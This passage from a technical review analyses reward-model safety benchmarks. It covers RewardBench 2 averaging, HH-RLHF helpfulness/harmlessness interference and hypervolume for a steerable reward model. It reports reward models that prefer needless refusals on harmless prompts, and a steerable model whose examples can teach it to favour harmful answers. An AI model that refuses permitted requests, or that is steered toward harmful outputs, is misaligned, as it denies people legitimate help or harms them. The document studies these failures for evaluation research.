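It is also strict, since one badly scored answer is enough to fail a prompt. With seven right and seven wrong answers, a random scorer would meet the ranking condition once in 3,432 tries. If guessing earns almost nothing on Ties and 25% elsewhere, it averages about 21% over the six domains, which adds 1.4 points to the 8.5 in the calculation above. One of the deliberately bad reward models scored 54.2% on the first RewardBench, which is close to guessing, and 22.1% on RewardBench 2, which is close to this estimate.

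The official code runs LLM judges differently on Ties than on the other domains. It has them rate each answer separately because a Ties prompt can have more than 20 answers, according to the project's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Malik and colleagues found that judges rating on a scale of 1 to 10 often give several answers the same score. This probably helps on Ties, because the spread among right answers is zero when a judge gives each of them a 9.

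### Scores by domain

The table shows official results in per cent from 2025. The average gives each domain equal weight.

| Scorer | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
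| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 72.9 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 56.8 | 62.3 | 33.1 | 64.9 |

Precise instructions were the hardest domain for every scorer in the table. A short program can check whether each sentence ends with an emoji, but a reward model has to detect one missing emoji in a fluent answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in maths, where it could work through the problem before judging, but fell well behind Skywork in Focus.

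A reward model's scores in each domain depend heavily on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two public collections of preference pairs. The best model trained on the Tulu collection scored 75.4% in Factuality and 76.2% in Focus, compared with 62.5% and 92.3% for the Skywork collection. Their overall averages were close, at 69.4% and 70.5%, so the average would not help a developer who cares mainly about factual errors choose between them. Training on both collections gave 74.3% in Factuality and 90.7% in Focus.

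Later averages were only slightly higher. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge a written procedure and a store of rubrics, checklists and code-checking tools that it could open when needed. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, this raised the average from 81.1% to 85.0%. Adding material prepared for individual prompts, such as evidence about the answer, raised it to 86.0%. Pasting the general resources into the judge's prompt instead lowered the score to 77.7%.

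A steady average can hide large changes in individual domains. Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, updated an LLM judge on successive batches of Chatbot Arena votes, correcting it most strongly where its internal activations suggested that a verdict was unreliable. The average for Qwen3-14B barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.4%, but its safety score fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. Scores in four other domains rose by between 3 and 10 points, to 56.4% for factuality, 34.8% for precise instructions, 70.8% for maths and 89.8% for Focus.

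The training had no safety objective, and the updated judge had become less accurate on prompts where the right answer was a refusal. The Tulu model trained on Chatbot Arena votes had a similar problem in RM-Bench, where it preferred harmful answers. Further training on 900 comparisons from RewardBench 2 raised the judge's Safety accuracy on separate items from 54.0% to 78.6%, but its score fell two points on MT-Bench, an older test of agreement with human preferences.

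RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench give similar rankings, though less similar than the published correlation suggests. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 across their 17 reward models. The correlation calculated from their figures drops to 0.78 without the three deliberately bad models, which score far below the rest on both tests.

### Averages that do not compare

The official average counts all six domains equally, so one Ties prompt affects it almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Researchers who average differently get different numbers from the same results. The table shows the 2025 scores of three reward models, recalculated under four averaging rules.

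| Rule | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six domains, equal weight (official) | 84.1 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| Ties dropped, five domains, equal weight | 84.7 | 74.5 | 77.1 |
| Ties score replaced with 95% | 86.4 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| All 1,865 items, equal weight | 88.7 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

INF-ORM beats the small Skywork model under the official rule but loses to it under the other three. The ranking changes because of the Ties subset, where INF-ORM scored 86.2% and the Skywork model 67.4%.

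*Beyond Rubrics* drops the Ties domain because its judges pick a single best answer. It uses 100 items from each remaining domain to develop its method and tests on the other 1,263. Only 60 of those are precise instruction items, so each one is worth 1.7 percentage points of that domain's score.

Xu and colleagues keep Ties but replace the margin score with a choice among answers. Their judges, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, score between 93% and 96% this way, while GPT-4o scored 78.2% under the official rule. Choosing one right answer is much easier than scoring every right answer above every wrong one while keeping the right answers' scores close together. Xu and colleagues warn that their Ties scores and averages are not comparable with the published ones.

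The difference is harder to spot in other papers. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports an overall score of 82.3% for Qwen3-32B with written rubrics. That figure matches an average over all items, whereas weighting its six domain scores equally gives 79.4%. Chen and colleagues list the 82.3% in the same column as official averages, where it appears to beat the plain Qwen3.5-27B judge at 81.1%, but with equal weights it would score lower than that judge. Two other entries in the column exclude the Ties domain, and one of them also excludes items with suspected label errors.

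Judges that compare answers two at a time can fail to reach a verdict. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs every comparison in both orders and counts a win only if the correct answer beats all the wrong ones. If it loses to none of them but some comparisons remain undecided, the item is a tie. Chen and colleagues count unresolved cases as failures, and point out that the system's own summaries leave them out of the total. A judge with 80 wins, 10 losses and 10 unresolved items scores 80% if unresolved items count as failures and 89% if they are left out.

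## Reward models trained to be helpful, harmless or both

RewardBench and RM-Bench both test safety with one subset that rewards refusing and another that rewards answering. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used these subsets to test reward models they had deliberately trained to favor either helpfulness or harmlessness. Because they chose the direction of each model's bias, their results show how clearly conflicting subsets expose a bias that an average score can easily hide.

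### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on HH-RLHF, the public version of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. They started from six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each, they trained a helpfulness-only reward model, a harmlessness-only reward model and a mixed one that used all the data. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

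The helpfulness-only models averaged 71.2% and the harmlessness-only models 71.8% on held-out pairs of the kind they were trained on. The mixed models averaged 67.3% on pairs of both kinds, although they were trained on more data than either of the other two types.

Tanwar and Atanasova then ran all the reward models on 25 tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They classed 17 of these as tests of helpfulness and eight as tests of harmlessness. On RewardBench's easiest chat pairs, the helpfulness-only models preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer to Alpaca 7B's 87.4% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the harmlessness-only models. The order reversed on the Chat Hard pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, with the harmlessness-only models scoring 74.3% and the helpfulness-only models 23.5%.

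Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to answers that only look helpful. But a reward model that preferred the less accommodating answer would produce both results. The two accuracies, 74.3% and 23.5%, add up to 97.8%, close to the 100% expected from two reward models that rank every pair in opposite orders.

### An average that hides a failure

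In RM-Bench, the correct response is a refusal for the 284 harmful prompts and an answer for the 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. The harmlessness-only models scored 97.4% on the harmful prompts but 11.6% on the harmless ones, where they preferred a needless refusal almost nine times out of ten. The helpfulness-only models scored 8.3% on the harmful prompts and 91.7% on the harmless ones, so they usually preferred an answer even when the prompt was harmful.

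The chance level on RM-Bench is almost certainly 50%, so a score of 11.6% reflects a consistent preference for the wrong answer. Tanwar and Atanasova describe RM-Bench as a best-of-N test, in which guessing could score well below 50%, but their results suggest that it compares answers in pairs. Their scores correspond to whole numbers of wins if each item has three comparisons (probably one for each style), but not if it has only one. In the chat domain, all three kinds of reward model average between 48% and 51%, about what guessing would score on pairs.

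The table shows three ways to average these results. The last column is the plain mean of the eight harmlessness tasks.

| Reward model | Refusal correct | Answer correct | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weighted by size | Mean of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness-only | 97.4% | 11.6% | 54.5% | 66.8% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness-only | 8.3% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
| Mixed | 84.0% | 57.8% | 70.9% | 74.7% | 60.6% |
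| A rule that always prefers refusals | 100% | 0% | 50% | 64.4% | about 75% |

The harmlessness-only models average about 67% when tasks are weighted by size, close to the 64.4% that a rule of always preferring refusals would score. On the unweighted mean of the eight tasks, they score ten points higher than the models trained to be both helpful and harmless, because refusing is correct in six of the eight. Always preferring refusals would score higher than either group on this mean.

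The proportion of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer in a benchmark can also reverse a ranking. RewardBench takes its two subsets from XSTest, with 154 prompts to refuse and 250 to answer. The one-sided models failed there in the same way. The harmlessness-only models scored 98.7% on the prompts to refuse and 5.8% on those to answer, while the helpfulness-only models scored 11.5% and 91.4%. Weighted by subset size, the averages are 41.2% for the harmlessness-only models and 60.9% for the helpfulness-only models. The harmlessness-only models score higher in RM-Bench, where most of the prompts are harmful.

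Weighting the subsets equally removes the effect of their size, but a reward model that guesses on every prompt would also average about 50%. An evaluation has to report the two accuracies separately or combine them in a formula such as their product, which falls towards zero when either accuracy does.

### Behavioural retention

Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how much of the specialists' ability survived in the mixed models. They define behavioural retention as

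retention = (items that the mixed model and at least one specialist get right) / (items that at least one specialist gets right)

Suppose the helpfulness-only model gets 60 of 100 items right, and the harmlessness-only model gets 50 right, including 30 of the same items. At least one specialist is then right on 80 items. If the mixed model gets 48 of those 80 right, its retention is 0.6. The other 20 items don't affect retention.

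Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. It reached 0.96 on one set of ordinary chat pairs and 0.87 on offensive requests that call for a refusal, but only 0.24 on the Chat Hard pairs with a similar but different prompt. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behaviour, such as general helpfulness and simple refusals, but damages finer judgement. Even when the mixed models kept the right preference, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists'.

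A mixed model that guessed would have a retention of 0.5 on pairs and 0.25 on items with four answers, which averages 0.44 over the helpfulness tasks and 0.47 over the harmlessness tasks. The published averages are not much higher. Retention can also be low because the specialists themselves did little better than guessing. On RewardBench 2's Factuality items, they scored 27.7% and 32.5%, when guessing gives 25%, so the retention of 0.40 there is weak evidence of interference.

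The 0.24 on Chat Hard, by contrast, is well below chance. The mixed models tended to rank responses as the helpfulness-only models did, and so failed most of the pairs that the harmlessness-only models got right. The make-up of the training data may explain this. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited HH-RLHF and found that about 73% of it concerns helpfulness.

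### Neurons that both goals use

To locate the interference inside the models, Tanwar and Atanasova examined individual neurons, the units whose activations make up a model's calculations. For each specialist, they averaged every neuron's activation over data for that specialist's goal and selected the 10% with the highest averages. They then set these neurons to zero (ablation) and repeated the tests.

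Ablating the neurons lowered the harmlessness-only models' scores on the harmlessness tasks by 12 points and the helpfulness-only models' scores on the helpfulness tasks by 7 points. It also raised the helpfulness-only models' scores on the harmlessness tasks by about 5 points and the harmlessness-only models' scores on the helpfulness tasks slightly. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that these neurons promote one goal and inhibit the other.

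The gains in accuracy after ablation may occur because the damaged reward models guess more often. Guessing lowers accuracy where it was above chance and raises it where it was below. After ablation, the harmlessness-only models fell from 97.4% to 73.4% where refusing was right and rose from 11.6% to 36.1% where answering was right, so both scores moved towards the chance level of 50%. The harmlessness-only and helpfulness-only models each ended up closer to chance on 22 of the 25 tasks. The selected neurons matter, since ablating randomly chosen ones had less effect, but the gains are weak evidence that these neurons inhibit the opposite goal.

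The two specialists built from the same language model rely on many of the same neurons. Of the neurons selected for either goal, about half were selected for both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on the harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on the helpfulness tasks. Ablating either group of neurons selected for only one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of these groups, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

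In a last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations from each specialist into the same neurons of the mixed model, which is called patching. They recorded +1 when the copies from both specialists moved accuracy on a task in the same direction, −1 when they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 when neither had an effect. On the harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.5, or roughly three disagreements for every agreement, while randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.375. On the helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged practically zero (−0.039).

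The shared neurons therefore seem to carry opposed information about safety prompts. This is not very surprising, because the specialists give opposite results on those prompts. It also does not establish that sharing neurons causes the mixed models' lower accuracy. A direct test would be to train a mixed model that keeps the two goals in separate neurons and see whether its accuracy recovers.

### The labels as a rival explanation

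The training labels may cause much of the interference that Tanwar and Atanasova treat as a conflict between two goals. When a question is harmless, neither refusing nor answering does any harm, so a reward model that measured only harm should choose between them at chance and score about 50%. The harmlessness-only models scored 11.6%. Harmlessness is also no reason to prefer Alpaca 7B's weak answers when the request is ordinary. The goals do conflict on harmful prompts, where the most helpful answer is the dangerous one, but the preference for refusing harmless prompts must have another cause, probably the training data.

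Bai and colleagues had annotators mark the more harmful of two answers without judging whether the other was useful. They suspected that a reply like "I can't answer that" would be enough to score very well on harmful requests. Their data showed what to avoid but gave almost no examples of a thoughtful reply to such a request. They advised other developers to have annotators mainly choose the more beneficial answer.

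Chehbouni and colleagues read roughly 4,200 of the answers labelled better in the harmlessness data. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing a row of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been labelled better because the alternative was worse. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) dropped 903 of the 2,307 harmlessness test pairs as toxic in its cleaned version of HH-RLHF.

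A reward model trained on such labels learns that a failed answer can be good, which would explain the preference for Alpaca 7B. Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset, and argue that some of its flaws have been mistaken for an inevitable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

The two parts of HH-RLHF also differ in their prompts. Conversations in the helpfulness part are often about cooking, history or holidays, while those in the harmlessness part are more often about digital piracy, relationships or alcohol. Bai and colleagues suggested that a mixed reward model may learn to recognize which kind of prompt it has been given and score the answer accordingly. This strategy would fail on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Consistent with this, the mixed models scored 57.8% on such prompts, compared with 84.0% on harmful ones.

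Other datasets produce less interference. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train language models on one goal and then on another, in both orders. On HH-RLHF, the second round of training partly undid the first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, harmlessness stayed stable. On UltraFeedback, where both goals reward accurate answers that address the prompt, training on one could improve the other. The UltraFeedback result is weak evidence about safety, since neither goal there involves refusing. But the contrast between the two safety datasets suggests that the amount of interference depends on the data as well as the goals. Repeating the 54-model experiment on answers each labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness would help separate the effect of the data from that of the goals.

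### Larger and stronger models

Experiments on small models may overstate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. When they increased the weight of the harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. They also found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised those of their largest models, and they warned against extrapolating from small models. However, their reward models trained on only one kind of data still scored far below chance on the other.

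The SmolLM2 models show a similar trend. From 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the mixed models' scores rose from 76.3% to 93.9% on RM-Bench's harmful prompts and from 57.6% to 64.6% on its harmless ones. On held-out training pairs, the mixed model went from about six points behind the specialists to about one. The GPT-2 models show no clear trend with size.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) appeared to find a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among much stronger models. The benchmark tested 19 reward models and LLM judges on real users' prompts, with answers from 14 language models and labels based on GPT-4's ratings. Its harmlessness labels do not simply reward refusal, because if two answers are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance counts as better. Among ten of the strongest models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation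 of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the ten in helpfulness and last in harmlessness, while GPT-4o ranked seventh in helpfulness and first in harmlessness.

The negative correlation depends on leaving out the weaker models. Across all 19 models, the same best-of-N scores give a correlation of +0.55, because models that are poor at one goal tend to be poor at the other. Selecting models by their overall score also pushes the correlation down, since a model that scores low on one goal is kept only if it scores high on the other. If two normally distributed scores were unrelated, keeping the better half by total score would give a correlation of about −0.47.

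The figure is also sensitive to how it is calculated. Averaging in the pairwise results and taking the ten models with the highest overall scores gives −0.21. With ten models, a rank correlation must be beyond about ±0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Zhou and colleagues add that some LLM judges gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of the judges' own safety rules, which can lower a judge's harmlessness score even if it has no preference for harmful answers.

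## Hypervolume for a steerable reward model on opposing safety prompts

The reward models in the previous section had fixed standards, so changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness required training a new model. A steerable reward model takes its standard from examples or instructions at the time of use. A children's tutoring service and a security company could use the same reward model with different examples.

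Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a steerable reward model and tested it on RM-Bench's two safety subsets. They summarized the results as a hypervolume, which is the area of outcomes that a set of results matches or beats. The hypervolume was 0.99 on RM-Bench and 0.40 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, but these numbers are not comparable because each dataset's labels limit how large the area can be.

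### A reward model that learns from examples in its input

Hong and colleagues call their method variational in-context reward modeling (ICRM). The input starts with example preference pairs and no written instructions. A new prompt and one answer to it follow. An ordinary reward model would return one number for that answer, but ICRM returns two, a utility u and a confidence value s. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, these give

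μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1, where softplus(s) = ln(1 + e^s)

The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula, so μ is the predicted probability that A is preferred to B. The second line gives τ, the model's confidence in that probability. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is. If μ is 0.8, the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.16 when τ is 5 and 0.06 when τ is 50.

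The training loss has two parts:

loss = −(expected value of ln z) + (λ/N) × KL

Here z is the probability that the chosen answer is preferred, N is the number of examples, and λ is a constant. KL measures how far the Beta distribution is from a flat one, which treats every probability as equally plausible. The first part pushes the predicted probability towards 1, and the second holds it back, less strongly when there are more examples. Hong and colleagues prove that for a single comparison the loss is lowest at

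μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ) and τ = 2 + N/λ

With λ = 0.1, one example gives a target probability of 0.917 and a τ of 12, while 16 examples give a target of 0.994 and a τ of 162. The ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty has no such target, because it keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. The target and τ depend only on λ and the number of examples, so a high τ is not evidence that the examples agreed with one another.

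The clearest sign that the examples change the model's standard comes from safety pairs that Hong and colleagues tested twice, once with the safe answer labeled as better and once with the harmful one labeled as better.

| Reward model | Accuracy, safe answer better | Accuracy, harmful answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 87.2% | 12.8% |
| ICRM, 1 example | 68.9% | 54.8% |
| ICRM, 4 examples | 87.8% | 85.8% |
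| ICRM, 32 examples | 89.4% | 88.4% |

With four examples, ICRM could already follow either standard. This flexibility is also a risk, so Hong and colleagues recommend restricting access to examples that would teach the model to prefer harmful answers.

The gain in general accuracy is less impressive. ICRM's average on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored 70.2% with none. The examples mostly made up for ICRM's low starting accuracy. They did carry useful information, though, since adding 64 examples to the ordinary model's input lowered its average to 67.8%.

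### Five mixes of answering and refusing

Hong and colleagues call RM-Bench's two safety subsets "should respond" (the harmless prompts that sound alarming) and "should refuse" (the harmful ones). They gave ICRM examples of both kinds in five mixes, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples showed that answering was right.

Each mix gives one accuracy on "should respond" and one on "should refuse", which can be plotted as a point. Dominance works for these points as it does for answers, with the two accuracies as the criteria. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto frontier, where no other mix raises one accuracy without lowering the other. For example, a mix with accuracies of 70% and 85% is not on the frontier if another mix gives 80% and 90%.

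Depending on the examples, the accuracy of the ICRM version built on Llama-3.2-3B ranged from about 20% to 100% on "should respond" and from about 75% to 100% on "should refuse".

### Calculating the area

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define hypervolume for costs, where lower is better. For accuracies, where higher is better, the hypervolume of a set of results S is

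H(S) = area of all points q with r ≤ q ≤ p for at least one p in S

The inequalities must hold for both accuracies, and r is a fixed reference point, which Hong and colleagues set to (0, 0). Each result then covers the rectangle from the origin to that result, and overlapping areas count once.

The easiest way to calculate the area is to sort the results by accuracy on "should respond" and add up vertical strips. Each strip runs from the previous result's accuracy to the current one's, and its height is the current result's accuracy on "should refuse". The table shows this calculation for an invented frontier.

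| Share of "respond" examples | Should respond | Should refuse | Width of strip | Area of strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.294 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.024 |

The strips add up to a hypervolume of 0.853. A perfect result of (1, 1) would cover the whole square and score 1.

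For a single result, the hypervolume is the product of the two accuracies. A reward model that guesses is at (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.25. One that always prefers refusals is at (0, 1) and scores 0. The harmlessness-only models in the previous section would score 0.11.

The main argument for hypervolume is that it agrees with dominance. If for every result in set B, set A has one at least as good on both accuracies, and the reverse is not true, then A has the larger hypervolume. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, call this property Pareto compliance and write that only hypervolume and its variants were known to have it before their work.

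Average accuracy does not have this property. The first four results in the table have a mean accuracy of 77%. Adding the fifth gives users another useful option and raises the hypervolume by 0.024, but it lowers the mean to 75%.

A setting that scores 0 on either axis is an exception, because its rectangle has no area. Adding a setting at (0, 1) to the table, for example, would extend the frontier to perfect refusal without increasing the hypervolume. A reward model that users could switch between always refusing and always answering would therefore score 0, although it follows both requests completely.

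### A high score on RM-Bench does not require steering

ICRM's hypervolume on RM-Bench rose from below 0.95 with one example to above 0.98 with 32. The Qwen3-4B version scored higher than the Llama version at every number of examples. Hypervolume reached 0.99 in an ablation study of how the training objective contributes to steering.

Scores this high are possible because the two subsets contain different prompts. No pair has one label that favors answering and another that favors refusing, so a single reward model can get every pair right and score 1 without using the examples.

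An even mix of examples shows the model harmless prompts where answering is right and harmful prompts where refusing is right, so it teaches the correct rule for both subsets rather than a compromise. The extreme mixes each leave out half of that rule. If the Llama version's extreme results were about (0.20, 1.00) and (1.00, 0.75), those two settings alone would cover a hypervolume of 0.80, and the middle mixes would have to supply the rest.

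Hong and colleagues left fixed reward models out of this comparison because each gives only one result, and they considered hypervolume meaningful only for a whole frontier. Hypervolume can also be calculated for a single result, though. Their ordinary reward model averaged 96.0% on RM-Bench's safety prompts. If that average gives both subsets equal weight, the model's hypervolume, which is the product of the two accuracies, is about 0.92 however the errors are divided between them. This model, which has no steering, would then be only about 0.06 behind ICRM, whose hypervolume combines the best parts of five settings.

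### When the same pair has two opposed labels

Unlike RM-Bench, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives each pair of answers one label for which is more helpful and another for which is less harmful. The two labels agree on some pairs and conflict on the rest. When they conflict, a reward model that matches one label must miss the other.

Let c be the share of pairs with opposed labels. A reward model can match only one label on each of these pairs, but it can match both labels on the others. Its two accuracies therefore satisfy

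helpfulness accuracy + harmlessness accuracy ≤ c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c

On the chart, this limit is a sloping line that cuts a triangle off the top right corner of the square. Two sides of the triangle have length c, so its area is c²/2, and

hypervolume ≤ 1 − c²/2

If every pair has opposed labels, the hypervolume cannot exceed 0.5. With only five settings it stays below 0.5, because the rectangles leave gaps under the line. The best arrangement puts the five results at helpfulness accuracies of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. Each strip is then 1/6 wide, the heights fall from 5/6 to 1/6, and the total area is 5/12, or about 0.42.

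The same reasoning gives a ceiling on hypervolume for any share c of opposed pairs. With five settings, the ceiling is 1 − 5c²/8 when c is at most 0.8, and 5(2 − c)²/12 when c is larger.

| Share of opposed pairs | Highest sum of accuracies | Ceiling, unlimited settings | Ceiling, five settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
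| 75% | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

ICRM's 0.40 on PKU-SafeRLHF could therefore be a poor result or a nearly perfect one. If all the pairs had opposed labels and there were five settings, it would be 96% of the maximum. But Hong and colleagues do not state in the paper or its appendices how they chose these pairs or whether all of them had opposed labels, so the maximum of 0.42 may not apply.

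Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF do not seem to put helpfulness and safety in sharp conflict. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), a study of trade-offs between two models, took about 90,000 of the pairs and kept those where the more helpful answer was not the safer one and the two answers differed in harm severity. This left 3,552 pairs, or about 4%. The filter also removes milder conflicts, in which both answers have the same severity level, so the share of pairs with opposed labels could be higher. If it were 4%, the ceiling would be 0.999.

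Other data contain far more conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward model on answers from a language model that had not been optimized for either goal. The two reward models ranked only 26% of answer pairs the same way on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF. If the other 74% counted as opposed labels, the ceiling with five settings would be 0.66. Some of that disagreement may come from reward model errors, which human labels would not reproduce.

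ICRM's own results suggest that Hong and colleagues probably selected the pairs behind the 0.40 for having opposed labels. A reward model's two accuracies can differ by at most c, the share of pairs with opposed labels, because the labels are identical on all the other pairs. In the test with 32 examples, ICRM matched the safety labels on 89.4% of pairs. If it did as well on the pairs used for the hypervolume, its helpfulness accuracy at that setting was at least 0.894 − c, and that setting alone contributed at least 0.894 × (0.894 − c) to the hypervolume. For the total to be only 0.40, c must be at least 0.45. An unfiltered sample is unlikely to have opposed labels on so many pairs.

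### Whether the model follows the requested mix

Hypervolume does not depend on which mix of examples produced which result. If the results in the invented table were reversed, so that more "respond" examples led to more refusals, the area would still be 0.853. A developer who relied on that reward model would get the opposite of the requested behaviour.

Hong and colleagues measured this separately on pairs of choices in moral dilemmas. They reversed the labels on a set share of the examples and checked how far the model's preferences moved. If 30% of the examples had reversed labels, a model that followed the mix exactly would agree with the original labels on 70% of the test pairs. When each mix counts equally, the calibration error is

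calibration error = average of |requested share − observed accuracy|

Suppose the requested shares are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the observed accuracies are 10%, 20%, 45%, 80% and 95%. The gaps are 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 6 points. Hong and colleagues also reported the root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to large misses and is 6.3 points here.

The four ICRM versions compared differed in base model and KL penalty strength, and all had lower errors than an LLM judge on both measures. The Qwen3-4B version with λ = 0.1 followed the mixes most closely.

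However, accuracy is a questionable target for this test. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first option in every dilemma. A reward model that has learned this gives the first option a probability of 0.7 and ranks it first every time. Its accuracy is then 100%, so its calibration error is 30 points. The model would score better if it ranked the second option first in 30% of the pairs, which is a different skill from estimating how divided people are.

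Good calibration can also reduce the hypervolume. When all labels are opposed, a model that follows the five mixes exactly has helpfulness accuracies of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% and a hypervolume of 0.375. The maximum of 0.42 requires accuracies between 17% and 83%, which miss the requested shares by 10 points on average. If all the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs were opposed, ICRM's 0.40 would be higher than the 0.375 from following five evenly spaced mixes exactly.

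The safety pairs with reversed labels show the same problem. With 32 examples, ICRM matched the original labels on 89.4% of pairs under one standard and the reversed labels on 88.4% under the other. Its accuracies on the original and reversed labels were therefore (0.894, 0.106) under the first standard and (0.116, 0.884) under the second. The combined hypervolume of these two points is only 0.185, less than the 0.25 for guessing, even though the model followed each standard well. Settings between the two would add area, but the hypervolume is low because it treats switching between opposed standards as a failure to satisfy both at once.

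### How the reference point and the number of settings change the result

The choice of reference point can reverse a ranking by hypervolume. Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, give an example with two sets of results, where the first set has a hypervolume of 44 to the second's 40 with one reference point, but 48 to 49 with another.

This can happen with accuracies too. Suppose reward model A has one setting, at (0.80, 0.80), and reward model B has two, at (1.00, 0.55) and (0.55, 1.00).

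| Reference point | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the level of guessing | 0.09 | 0.05 |

B wins when the area is measured from zero accuracy, and A wins when it is measured from 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Schäpermeier and Kerschke explain that a distant reference point gives more weight to results at the ends of the frontier, where B is strong. Measuring from 50% seems more natural because guessing achieves that much. But if all the labels were opposed, it couldn't distinguish between reward models, because no result could exceed 50% on both criteria and every model would score 0.

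Hypervolume also depends on the number of settings, because adding a setting can increase it but never reduce it. When every pair has opposed labels, the highest possible hypervolume is 0.25 with one setting, 0.33 with two, 0.42 with five and 0.46 with eleven. A study that tries more settings can therefore report a larger hypervolume for the same reward model. Some of that increase may be due to chance, since the calculation keeps the best result in each part of the chart.

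Hypervolume also doesn't account for which setting a developer will use. Only A is suitable for a product that needs at least 75% on both accuracies, but B may be more useful to a company that can choose a separate setting for each product.

The R2 indicator, which Schäpermeier and Kerschke study, requires an explicit assumption about users. Each user puts weight w on answering and 1 − w on refusing. The loss for a setting is the larger of w times its shortfall from 100% on "should respond" and (1 − w) times its shortfall from 100% on "should refuse". Each user gets the setting with the smallest loss, and R2 is the average of these smallest losses over all users.

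If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally common, R2 is 0.15 for A and 0.11 for B, so B is better. If all users weight the two criteria equally, the losses are 0.10 for A and 0.225 for B, so A is better. Schäpermeier and Kerschke showed that R2 agrees with dominance when the average is computed exactly over all weights. The usual approximation uses a fixed list of weights and can miss an improvement that matters only for weights between those on the list.

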